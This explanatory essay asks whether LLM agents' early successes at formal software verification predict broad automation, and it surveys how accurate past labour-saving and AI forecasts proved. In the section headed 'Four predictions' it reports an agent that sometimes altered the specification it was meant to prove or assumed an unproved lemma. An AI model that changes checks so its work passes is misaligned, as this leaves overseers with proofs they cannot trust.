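# Whether early LLM successes on easy tasks predict broad gains, and the record of past automation forecasts

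## What exactly is being predicted?

Automation forecasts usually extrapolate from what a new machine can already do to work it cannot yet do. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text and code that produce text, code or proofs on request, have prompted a new round of these forecasts. One concerns a small and difficult area of programming, proving mathematically that a program does what it should. For decades only a few specialists did this, at great expense. LLMs now do parts of it, and some computer scientists expect them to take over most of the rest. Sceptics expect a lasting plateau, in which LLMs keep their early gains but stop improving on the harder tasks that remain.

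Much of the recent work relies on agents, which are LLMs that run in a loop with tools so that they can act, see the result and try again. To prove a theorem, for example, an agent drafts a proof, runs the checking software, reads the error messages and edits the draft, often many times. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a common way of scoring.

### A function that returns the larger number

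Testing a program means running it on some inputs and looking at what comes out. Formal verification means proving, with mathematics that a machine checks, that the program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. The precise statement of what the program should do is its specification. Here is a complete example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker:

```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
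  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
{
  if a >= b { return a; } else { return b; }
}
```

The two lines that begin with "ensures" are the specification. Whenever the function returns, the result must be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. The part in braces is the program.

The checker follows each route through the code without running the program, treating a and b as unknown whole numbers. On one route, a is at least b and the result is a, so the result is at least as large as both inputs and equals one of them. On the other, b is larger and the result is b, so the same reasoning applies. There are no other routes, so the specification holds for every pair of whole numbers.

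Without the second "ensures" line, a program that returns the larger number plus one will pass. Given 3 and 5, it returns 6, which is at least 3 and at least 5. The program is wrong for every input, but the proof is still valid because the weakened specification only requires the result to be at least as large as each input. A program that returns a + b would also pass tests that used only positive numbers, but the checker rejects it because 3 and −5 give −2, which is less than 3. The checker is very good at finding the rare input that breaks a stated property, but it can't check a property that nobody stated. In a similar example from the Dafny guide, a function meant to compute absolute values always returns 0 and still satisfies the requirement that its result never be negative.

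A rejection can also mislead, because a checker may reject code that conflicts with the specification or correct code whose proof it cannot find by itself. When the code is correct, a person has to supply the missing reasoning. For large programs this is most of the work, and people do it in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, where they write the proof and the software checks each step.

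### What a proof used to cost

The usual yardstick is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, which had taken about 2.2 person-years to write, including a prototype in another language. Its developers had spent about 20 person-years producing 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of C. The proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, leaving out the code that starts the machine. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages.

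A second attempt would have taken less than the 20 person-years spent on the first, because about nine of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. NICTA (2009), the Australian institute that then housed the group, estimated that a repeat verification would take six person-years, compared with four to six for engineering a comparable kernel in the traditional way. The proof also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 found through early use of the kernel.

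Verification remained expensive afterwards. By 2017 the proofs had grown past 600,000 lines. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimated that verification cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering, and judged automated methods still too weak to find deep and large proofs by themselves. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's developers, still calls the breadth and depth of its verification unrivalled.

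### The forecast

On 8 December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argues that proofs are now too costly for most software. Writing them takes PhD-level training and a lot of labour, and he guesses that a few hundred people in the world can do it. The expected cost of the bugs is usually lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them, so leaving the proofs out is rational.

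The next premise is that LLM coding assistants are becoming good at writing proofs as well as code. Kleppmann grants that an expert still has to guide them, but writes that "it's not hard to extrapolate and imagine that process becoming fully automated" within a few years. This step matters most because the earlier premises describe the world of 2025, and the economics of verification will change as he predicts only if the extrapolation is right. In the email announcing the post, he wrote a little more carefully that fully automatic proof "seems within reach".

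If that step is granted, verification becomes far cheaper and many more programs become worth verifying. Demand for it also rises, because people who review AI-generated code by hand save little time, and a proof could replace the review. The common complaint that LLMs produce plausible nonsense matters less here, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Kleppmann concedes that someone must still make sure the specification is right, but he considers writing a specification far faster than writing a proof by hand, and he expects AI to help with specifications too. He thinks the last obstacle will be programmers' habits.

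Kleppmann links to three works as evidence for the extrapolation. A March 2025 study by JetBrains Research found promising results for the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three verification languages, according to Simon Willison's link blog (2025). *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes an attempt to translate a 2009 research paper about concurrent programs into Lean using Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The author wrote almost no Lean by hand. The agent completed about half of the plan and produced 2,535 lines, of which about 1,232 were proof.

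The result was surprising, as the author says repeatedly. A year earlier no comparable tool existed, and anyone who wanted a paper formalised had to learn to do it, find a willing expert or give up. But the author had to act as a "project manager" throughout, and thought the work took much longer than it would have by hand. The main reason was a rare kind of failure in which the agent got a concept wrong, wrote the error into its own comments and built on it. The result still passed the checker, so only an expert could notice the error.

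The checker's strictness is a good reason to expect agents to get better at finding proofs, because it rejects a failed proof immediately and the agent can retry all night. It is much less reason to expect that the expert will become unnecessary, because part of the expert's work at Galois was catching mistakes that the checker could not detect. The author still expected progress, and cited measurements by the evaluation group METR that showed agents completing longer tasks with each new model.

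### The sceptical reply

One objection is that early successes over-represent easy tasks, because people try a new tool where it seems likely to work and write about it when it does. Whatever made those tasks easy may be missing from the ones that remain. In AI research, treating a limited early success as evidence that the same path leads to the final goal is called the first-step fallacy.

In a Hacker News discussion of Kleppmann's forecast (2025), a commenter writing as "pron" argued that nobody knows what makes a task easy or hard for AI, so any forecast that AI will manage one thing and fail at another is a guess. If AI becomes able to prove substantial programs correct without help, which is among the hardest jobs in software, pron saw no reason it would still need people to choose the software and write the specification. Formal verification would then die out as a human activity instead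 of going mainstream. Another commenter replied that deciding what software people need is much harder than proving code correct, and that experience with coding agents already shows how much they gain from better feedback.

Of the two positions, the reply seems right. If nobody knows the order in which tasks will be automated, writing proofs may well be automated before choosing requirements. One reason to think so is that proofs have an automatic checker, which requirements lack.

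 Put more simply, the reply has the better of the exchange, though it leaves open how soon any of this happens.

The other objection is historical. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School, writing in Fortune (2026), recalls the housework robots promised at the 1964 World's Fair in New York, the productivity boom expected from 1990s computing, and the warnings in the 2010s that AI put up to half of all jobs at risk. This record is a fair reason for caution, but the forecasts failed in different ways. The household robots never arrived. The computers did arrive, but the productivity gains came late, after firms had reorganised their work. In the warnings about jobs, a claim about what software could do became a claim about employment. Anyone who uses this record against Kleppmann has to say which of these failures verification will repeat.

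### Four predictions

In a small experiment from September 2026, the answer to "does AI work for formal verification?" depended on what "work" meant. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, wrote specifications for a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be made true, and left nearly all the code and every proof to an agent. The agent completed the task, but it needed close supervision because it sometimes altered the specification or assumed a lemma it should have proved. The work went considerably faster than writing the program and its proofs by hand, but Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, thought that writing the program alone, without proofs, would probably have been quicker still. The experiment covered only one person and one small program.

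Capability is whether a tool can do a task given expert help, many attempts and a generous budget. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proves up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark built from the seL4 kernel. This is strong evidence of capability, but it doesn't show that the system could have done 77.6 per cent of the work. In the larger of the two stages of the original seL4 proof, about 80 per cent of the effort went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve.

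Reliability is how often the tool finishes without human help, and how much harm its failures do. Kleppmann's "fully automated" is a demanding claim about reliability. The 2009 proof of seL4 contained about 10,000 theorems. If a tool had a 99 per cent chance of proving each one, an expert should expect to be left with about 100, which are unlikely to be the easy ones. At 99.9 per cent, about ten would remain.

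Cost includes both the computing and the supervisors' time needed to finish a proof. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that, for security software written by agents, supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable hand verification. As a rough sense of scale, that ratio would reduce seL4's 20 person-years to between six and twelve person-months. The ratio excludes the computing bill, which can be large. Spiwack regularly used up a week's allowance in under two days.

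Total work depends on how many programs people verify and how many hours each one takes. If the hours per program fall to a tenth and people verify twenty times as many programs, total work doubles. Kleppmann's forecast is mostly about the number of programs, so it could come true without reducing total work.

| Prediction | What would count as a plateau | What would count against one |
|---|---|---|
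| Capability | Several generations of models fail on the same hard theorems, with the same help and budget, while scores on short proofs keep rising | New models prove theorems that defeated all earlier ones, and complete proofs on the scale of seL4 |
| Reliability | The share of long proofs that need an expert's rescue stops falling | Unaided completion rises on long proofs as well as short ones, and undetected conceptual errors become rarer |
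| Cost | Single lemmas get cheaper, but a whole verified program does not | The full price of a verified program keeps falling towards that of an ordinary tested one |
| Total work | Proofs get cheap, but hours per finished program stay level because the effort moves to specification and review | Ordinary teams deliver verified programs in fewer total hours than their unverified ones used to take |

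A single disappointing result would not settle any of these predictions, because a plateau has to last. A flattening score on one benchmark would not settle them either, since it may only mean that the benchmark has few unsolved tasks left. Each model has to be tested on the same hard tasks, preferably ones that are new to the models. seL4 is not ideal because its proofs are public, so a model that reproduces them may have seen them in training.

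## What did people expect labour-saving machines to do, and what happened?

People made predictions about total work long before computers, and enough time has passed to check them. A machine that doubles what a person produces in an hour can lead to twice the output in the same hours, the same output in half the hours, or something in between. A forecaster can therefore be right about how much a machine raises hourly output and badly wrong about the length of the working day, so forecasts of output and hours need separate scores.

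### Paradise within ten years

In 1833 Etzler, a German immigrant, published *The paradise within the reach of all men without labor* in Pittsburgh. He told readers that within ten years they could live in palaces, level mountains and cross the ocean on floating islands planted with gardens, all without working.

Etzler estimated from the performance of sailing ships that every 100 square feet of sail catches about one horsepower of wind. A wall of sails 200 feet high and a mile long would then catch 10,000 horsepower, which he equated with 100,000 men, or 200,000 once he allowed for the men's sleep. If every square mile of the globe, oceans included, had one such wall, the wind would do 80,000 times as much work as everyone alive. He added the tides, the waves and sunlight, and he planned to store energy by raising water to high ponds, as power companies now do. He thought that once readers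 accepted that the power existed, how to apply it was "of secondary importance".

Most of the difficulty lay in applying it. His farm machine would pull up trees and stones, then "with a little alteration" flatten the ground, and after a few more small changes sow the crop, harvest it and grind it. He referred readers to another work for the designs, but his most famous reviewer could not find it.

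That reviewer was Henry David Thoreau, who wrote in November 1843, according to Digital Thoreau's *A Note on the Text*. The ten years were up, and in *Paradise (to be) Regained* he reported "no signs of Eden yet". He checked some of Etzler's arithmetic and noticed that it made the waves a hundred times more powerful than the wind that raises them. He also objected that the scheme needed time, men and money. But he went on to claim that "no work can be shirked" and that machinery cannot make any really important work easier, which was about as wrong as Etzler's promise.

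Etzler's predictions about output had failed completely by his own deadline, although some of the marvels he described, such as travelling a thousand miles overland in a day, later became ordinary. He was also wrong about the end of labour, but the working week did shrink a great deal. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts the average full-time week in the United States at 69 hours in 1830 and 47 in 1930.

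Etzler did warn that if a machine run by a few men could supply thousands of families, the price of everyone else's labour would "sink almost to nothing". As a remedy, he proposed that ordinary people own the machines jointly by buying shares at twenty dollars each.

### The factory without skilled workers

Andrew Ure, a Glasgow professor who admired the new cotton mills, made a narrower forecast with better evidence. He wrote in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) that the most perfect manufacture "dispenses entirely with manual labour". He expected factory owners to get there by splitting each craft into simple operations and building a machine for each one, with "mere overlookers of machines" replacing skilled workers. One mill owner near Stockport expected to save £50 a week by using self-acting spinning machines and dismissing nearly forty men, who each earned about 25 shillings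 a week. Ure also listed jobs that steam power created, including jobs in mining, engineering and shipbuilding.

A US government report of 1899, published two generations after Ure wrote, recorded how long the same products took to make by hand and by machine. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) analysed a digitised version and found that producers had mechanised about half of the operations. Steam and other inanimate power accounted for only a quarter to a third of the productivity advantage of machine production. A finer division of labour and larger production runs also mattered a lot. Ure was right about output and the direction of change, but factories were still far from running without workers.

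Ure was less right about skill. He claimed that a power loom left its attendant "nearly nothing at all to do". Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, found that much of the labour saving in nineteenth-century weaving came from knowledge and skills the weavers acquired, rather than from the inventions, so a mill that bought the looms still had to wait for its workers to get good at using them.

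### Did machines lighten anyone's work?

In 1848, after decades of steam-powered factories in Britain, John Stuart Mill wrote in *The Principles of Political Economy* that it was questionable whether all the inventions so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". He didn't doubt that output had risen, but he thought population had grown along with it, so that more people lived the same life of drudgery while a larger number of manufacturers made fortunes. He expected machines to shorten work only once societies had fairer institutions and restrained their population growth.

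Karl Marx quoted Mill's remark and replied that Mill had mistaken the purpose of the machines. In *Machinery and Modern Industry*, Marx argued that a capitalist buys a machine to cheapen goods. Workers then need less of the day to produce the value of their own wages, and the owner keeps the value of what they produce in the rest. On this view, a more productive machine gives the owner no reason to shorten the working day.

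Mill's doubt was reasonable when he wrote. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) reviews wage estimates for the period. In one widely cited series, English real wages were almost flat until 1815 and less than 30 per cent above their 1780s level by the mid-1850s. Another historian concludes that workers got even these gains in exchange for longer and more intense hours in more dangerous workplaces.

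The evidence goes against his condition about population. The American population grew more than ninefold between 1830 and 1930, yet the working week fell by 22 hours.

Many people during the Industrial Revolution feared that machines would leave masses of workers with no job at all. Mokyr and colleagues find that this did not happen on a large scale. Machines could replace only a limited number of human activities, and they increased demand for others, such as repairing engines, supervising factories and keeping accounts. New products also created whole industries that economists had not foreseen. Nobody in 1815 could have predicted, for example, that the children of displaced weavers might become telegraph operators.

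The usual reassurance about automation is that it creates new tasks for people. This depends partly on machines being able to do only a narrow range of work. A power loom, for example, could not learn to keep accounts. How far the reassurance applies to LLMs depends on how many of the new tasks they can also do.

### Why weaving jobs grew

Weaving is the clearest case against Thoreau's claim that no work can be avoided. Power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, according to Bessen (2015), but the number of factory weaving jobs went up.

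Once each yard took a fiftieth of the labour, total work would fall only if sales grew less than fiftyfold. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) reports that in the American cotton industry as a whole, output per hour of labour rose nearly 30-fold over the century while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. The industry therefore needed roughly three times as much labour as before.

People bought so much more cloth largely because it became cheap. When mills compete, a loom that halves the labour needed to make a yard of cloth also pushes down the price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. In Bessen's simplest model, the price falls in step with the labour cost and incomes stay the same, so a one per cent gain in output per hour changes employment by the elasticity minus one, in per cent. Jobs grow if the elasticity is above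 one and shrink if it is below one.

Suppose weavers spend 100 hours making 100 yards, and a new loom halves both the labour and the price of each yard. Assuming for simplicity that the elasticity stays the same throughout the price cut, the results are:

| Price elasticity of demand | Yards sold afterwards | Hours of weaving afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2.13 (Bessen's estimate for American cotton in 1810) | 438 | 219 |
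| 1 (the break-even point) | 200 | 100 |
| 0.02 (Bessen's estimate for 1995) | 101 | 51 |

The same loom more than doubles the work in the top row and halves it in the bottom one. In 1810 cloth was expensive and most people had far less of it than they wanted. As cloth got cheaper, they bought more clothes and then found less urgent uses for it, such as curtains. Eventually they had about as much as they wanted, and further price cuts hardly increased sales. American mills making broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s.

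In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen finds the same rise and fall in American steel and car manufacturing. Automation eventually stopped creating jobs in all three industries, so the pattern is not a law that automation creates jobs. Bessen also explains it after the event, with elasticities estimated from up to two centuries of sales and prices. Nobody had those data in 1810, and nobody has them for verified software now. Kleppmann expects cheap proofs to sell as cheap cotton did in 1810. He may be right, but the falling cost of a proof is not evidence that demand will grow that way.

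The effect of cash machines on bank teller jobs was less clear-cut than people often suggest. Bessen reports that between 1988 and 2004 the machines helped to cut the average urban branch from 20 tellers to 13, while banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. These figures imply that the extra branches made up for most of the lost jobs, leaving about 7 per cent fewer urban tellers. The national number of teller jobs did not fall.

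### What happened to the handloom weavers

The weaving jobs that multiplied were in factories. The people who had woven by hand, at home or in small workshops, did terribly.

British handloom weavers earned about twice as much as factory workers in 1806 but 25 per cent less by 1820, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Their real wages fell to about a quarter of their peak and kept falling. Yet their numbers did not start to decline until the 1830s. Many hated the factories, which were dangerous and where they had less control over their own time. For at least the first two decades of the century, the factories could not have absorbed most of them anyway, and no other industry nearby was booming.

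Power looms destroyed the skilled trade of handloom weaving. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), a smaller number of power-loom workers on lower wages displaced several hundred thousand well-paid artisans. The economist David Ricardo, who had long held that machinery benefited everyone, retracted that view in 1821. According to the MIT Stone Center, he had seen the weavers' incomes collapse.

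Mokyr and colleagues are more optimistic about the long run and call the transition "by and large a one-generation affair". That may be a fair description of the economy, but one generation was the rest of a working life for a weaver who was thirty in 1815.

Factory weavers also had to wait for their share of the gains. Bessen writes that factory wages stagnated for decades and rose sharply only after skills and training became standardised. Late in the nineteenth century, weavers' pay pulled ahead of other workers'. The power loom would therefore have looked bad for weavers in 1830 but good for them in 1890.

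### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In the best-known forecast of this kind, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted at the start of the Great Depression that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He expected this to come from compound growth in capital and technical efficiency. The growth required was modest, about 1.4 per cent a year for a fourfold rise and 2.1 per cent for an eightfold rise. Keynes concluded that the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might be solved within the century if there were no important wars and no important growth in population.

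Keynes's fifteen-hour week was the amount of work he thought people would want, though people often remember it as the amount the economy would still need. He thought people would want some work to be contented, so they should share out what remained as widely as possible, and "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would be enough to satisfy them. He expected unemployment caused by machines, which he called "technological unemployment", to be temporary.

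Keynes's forecast for output held up very well. Friedman calculated in 2015 that American output per person was on track for the full eightfold increase, even after the financial crisis.

Keynes's forecast of working hours did badly, though not at first. The average American week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970, almost as fast as in the previous century. The decline then stopped, and the week was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012. By 2012 it had fallen by 8.5 of the 32 hours Keynes's forecast required. Even if it had matched the previous century's drop of 22 hours, the week would still have been 25 hours long.

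Productivity grew fast enough for the living standards Keynes predicted, or for a fifteen-hour week with a smaller improvement in living standards, but not for both together. Suppose output per person reaches eight times its 1930 level with people working 38.5 hours a week. If they worked fifteen hours at the same hourly output, and the same share of the population had jobs, output per person would be about 3.1 times its 1930 level (8 × 15 ÷ 38.5), below the bottom of Keynes's range.

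Friedman considers several explanations for why people took so much of the gain as output, and finds most of them hard to reconcile with the timing. Work had become more pleasant as people moved from farms and factories to offices, but that shift was well under way before the working week stopped shrinking. Habits and institutions change slowly, but they had already adjusted to a drop from nearly 70 hours to under 40, so it is odd that they would stop adjusting in the 1970s.

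Friedman's main explanation is inequality. Median family income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 per cent afterwards, so the typical family never received the gains that show up in output per person. The timing fits this explanation well, but his own wage figures suggest that it cannot be complete. Average hourly pay for nonsupervisory workers, in 2013 dollars, rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $20.13 in 2013. At the 2013 rate, a worker could earn the real pay of a 40-hour week in 1947 in about 24 hours, but very few people cut their hours that far. Some had no choice, because employers set the hours. Many wanted things that did not exist in 1947, or wanted to keep up with their neighbours, a desire that Keynes himself had admitted "may indeed be insatiable".

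Machines did save labour. The American working week was 30 hours shorter in 2012 than in 1830. Farmers and farm labourers made up about 45 per cent of American workers in 1870 and barely 1 per cent by the time Friedman wrote. Keynes had suggested that farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the usual human effort, and in farming the effort eventually fell even further.

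Weekly hours also miss the growth of retirement and holidays, so Keynes's forecast looks much less wrong when work is measured over a lifetime. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that a British man aged 20 in 1881 could expect to spend 49 per cent of his remaining waking hours at work. By 2011 the figure was 20 per cent. Part of the change comes from longer lives, but the expected number of working hours also fell, from about 114,000 to 71,000.

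### Housework

People expected washing machines, vacuum cleaners and gas stoves to reduce the work of running a home, as the power loom had reduced the work of making cloth. Researchers disagree about whether they did. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek compared American time-use surveys and found that full-time housewives did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. Time spent on laundry had gone up, because families owned more clothes and washed them more often.

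The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan offered a further explanation in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Men, children and servants had done much of the labour that the new equipment saved. With a modern stove, nobody had to chop wood, usually a man's job, but somebody still had to cook, and people now expected more varied meals. Servants left as the machines arrived, so one woman did work that several people had once shared.

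In 2009 the economist Valerie Ramey published new estimates of time spent on housework and family care that covered the whole population, not just full-time housewives. By her estimates, women of prime working age spent about six hours less a week on this work in 1965 than in 1900, and another twelve hours less by 2005. Men of the same ages spent about thirteen hours more a week in 2005 than in 1900. Averaged over everyone, the time rose slightly over the century.

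Much of the disagreement comes from researchers counting different people. If fewer women are full-time housewives, the average time all women spend on housework can fall even when full-time housewives work as many hours as before. The machines clearly made chores such as washing sheets easier. By Ramey's figures, though, a century of these machines changed who did the housework much more than it changed the total time spent on it.

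### The automatic factory returns

After the Second World War, engineers revived Ure's idea with electronics in place of steam. In November 1946 *Fortune* published "Machines Without Men", in which Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown described a factory that would run without workers. Four years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a book, described in The American Interest's history of the debate, explaining how such a factory could control itself. Sensors would measure what a machine was doing and feed the result back so the machine could correct itself without an operator. Steel rolling and canning already worked partly this way. Wiener predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke".

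John Diebold, a consultant who did more than anyone to popularise the word "automation", was more careful. In 1952 he argued that a company could not get an automatic factory by adding a few clever machines to an old one. It had to redesign the process, and sometimes the product, around them. That takes time, and he did not expect computers to sweep quickly through the whole economy. He thought a three-day week was possible eventually. (He also expected videophones to be commonplace by 1969.)

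The first industrial robot, the Unimate, worked but spread slowly. In 1961 General Motors installed one in a New Jersey plant, where it lifted red-hot door handles and dropped them into cooling liquid, a job workers were glad to give up. But labour was plentiful and the robots were expensive and unproven, so most American manufacturers did not adopt them.

The forecasts continued despite this. In 1964 a group of 35 activists, academics and technologists sent President Johnson an open letter, *The Triple Revolution*, arguing that computers joined to self-regulating machines, which they called "cybernation", would give the economy almost unlimited capacity while needing fewer and fewer workers. Productivity had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year for three years, and they expected it to grow even faster. At 3.5 per cent, output per hour doubles every twenty years. Since unemployment was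 also high, they concluded that machines were already displacing people, and they called for a guaranteed income for everyone.

President Johnson's national commission on automation disagreed with this view in 1966. Unemployment had already fallen, and the commission blamed its earlier level on the government's failure to keep demand growing. It also surveyed the country's 36 largest industries and found automation spreading much more slowly than anecdotes suggested. It thought 16 of them were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade.

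The commission was right about the 1960s. Unemployment dropped to 3.4 per cent by the end of the decade, which is hard to reconcile with Norbert Wiener's predictions or those in the letter. Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s instead of speeding up. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener imagined that by 2000 lower-middle-class Americans would work two-thirds as many hours as in 1965, or roughly 26 a week, but the average workweek stayed close to 39 hours.

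But the commission's members were too confident about the years that followed. One of them, the sociologist Daniel Bell, said that full employment was no problem for a modern government willing to use its fiscal powers. In 1975 American unemployment reached 9 per cent. According to The American Interest, automation began to eliminate large numbers of factory jobs at about the same time, years after the public debate about it had ended. The American steel industry employed more than 500,000 production workers in 1958, but only 100,000 by 2011.

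## How accurate were such forecasts when someone scored them?

Famous forecasts, such as those of Etzler and Keynes, are a poor sample for judging accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts come true. People retell half of the failures, because they are funny, but only one in twenty of the successes, because a correct forecast soon looks obvious. The retold forecasts then include ten failures and four successes. A reader who relies on them will think forecasters are wrong 71 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

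Some collections deliberately leave out the successes. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), covers only things "that we thought would happen but which failed to materialise", such as sweets made from sawdust. That is a sensible way to study mistakes, but it can't show how common they are. Someone could also collect forecasts that were too timid. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* points out that mobile phones and computers did far better than many people expected, sometimes including their inventors.

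To measure accuracy, someone has to fix a list of forecasts first and then mark all of them.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener imagined a 26-hour working week by 2000, and also published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by then. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently mark every item on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that it might still happen, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower.

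About 45 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts passed. The highest-scoring forecasts were about cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasting and lasers. Two of the four lowest-scoring were about human hibernation. The list contained only things that Kahn and Wiener expected to happen, so they could err only by being too optimistic. Failing to foresee an important invention did not lower their score.

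Whether 45 per cent is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the items. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and called them even bets, give or take a factor of five. That means chances of between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have given the main-list items chances above 83 per cent. On this reading they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser adds that many items were vague, that Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and that nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same list. Without such ratings, it is hard to say how much skill a score of 45 per cent took.

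Accuracy also varied widely between fields. When Albright divided the forecasts into nine groups, those about computers and communication were about 80 per cent correct, and no other group did better than 50 per cent. He recommends looking for sustained trends in the underlying technology, where falling costs let more people experiment and their work keeps the trend going. Computing had such a trend for the rest of the century, but hibernation never did.

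### How much depends on the marker

Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent accuracy on 147 predictions. An independent reviewer scored the Wikipedia list behind that claim and got 7 per cent. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about what the predictions meant and whether they had come true. Only about eight percentage points come from the higher figure's inclusion of 12 "essentially correct" predictions, which were off by a year or two.

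The same reviewer worked through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the targets personally. Every one had a poor record. Patrick Dixon scored 10 per cent, the best result among those with enough clear predictions to mark, and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent. A common mistake was to assume that rapid growth would continue or speed up. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In the United States it was then rising by about a fifth of a year annually.

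The reviewer then added some people remembered for good forecasts. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 per cent, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's extreme predictions. Choosing people for their good records reintroduces selection bias, and a hit rate like Caplan's means little unless the forecasts were difficult.

### When would machines match people?

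*How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for AI with roughly human mental abilities, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 gave dates 16 to 25 years after they were made, as did 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the failed ones.

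The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert" recorded how a prediction was made, not who made it. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the people who made them. Among researchers working on human-level general intelligence, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent among futurists and 27 per cent among other AI researchers. The old saying that AI is always twenty years away therefore fits the first two groups better than other AI researchers, although the numbers are small.

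The fifteen failures also can't give a hit rate, because until human-level AI arrives, every forecast that comes due must fail. Similarly, every forecast of powered flight that had come due by 1902 had failed, but those failures were little help in predicting whether anyone would fly in 1903, when the first powered flight took place.

The best-known failure is the forecast by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. It is usually dated to 1965, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960. It failed by a wide margin on either date. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Simon had already said that machines that "think, that learn, and that create" existed, according to Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020). He expected a computer to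 be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, forty years after the lecture.

Besides his twenty-year forecast about what machines could do, Simon made a forecast about jobs. He expected firms to automate the tasks in which machines had the greatest advantage over people and leave people the tasks in which that advantage was smallest. People would therefore keep jobs that involved handling rough and changeable surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving, and dealing with others face to face. This forecast described work in 1980 much better than his other forecast described machines.

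Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate how wild the early forecasts were. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article had other serious errors. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of opinion in the field. Only 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50 (after 2022). AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys. Surveys also include people who would never have made a public forecast.

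### The 47 per cent

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. It was the best-known warning about jobs of the 2010s.

*Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) describes how Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. With a group of machine-learning experts, Frey and Osborne judged whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They answered yes for 37. They then fitted a statistical model relating these answers to nine characteristics of the jobs, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted occupations with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk.

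The share of jobs counted as high-risk depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland calculate that it would be 64 per cent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 per cent with a cut-off of 0.9. They also question some of the original judgements. For instance, the group labelled accountants as fully automatable, although part of an accountant's job is to interview staff and advise on record-keeping systems.

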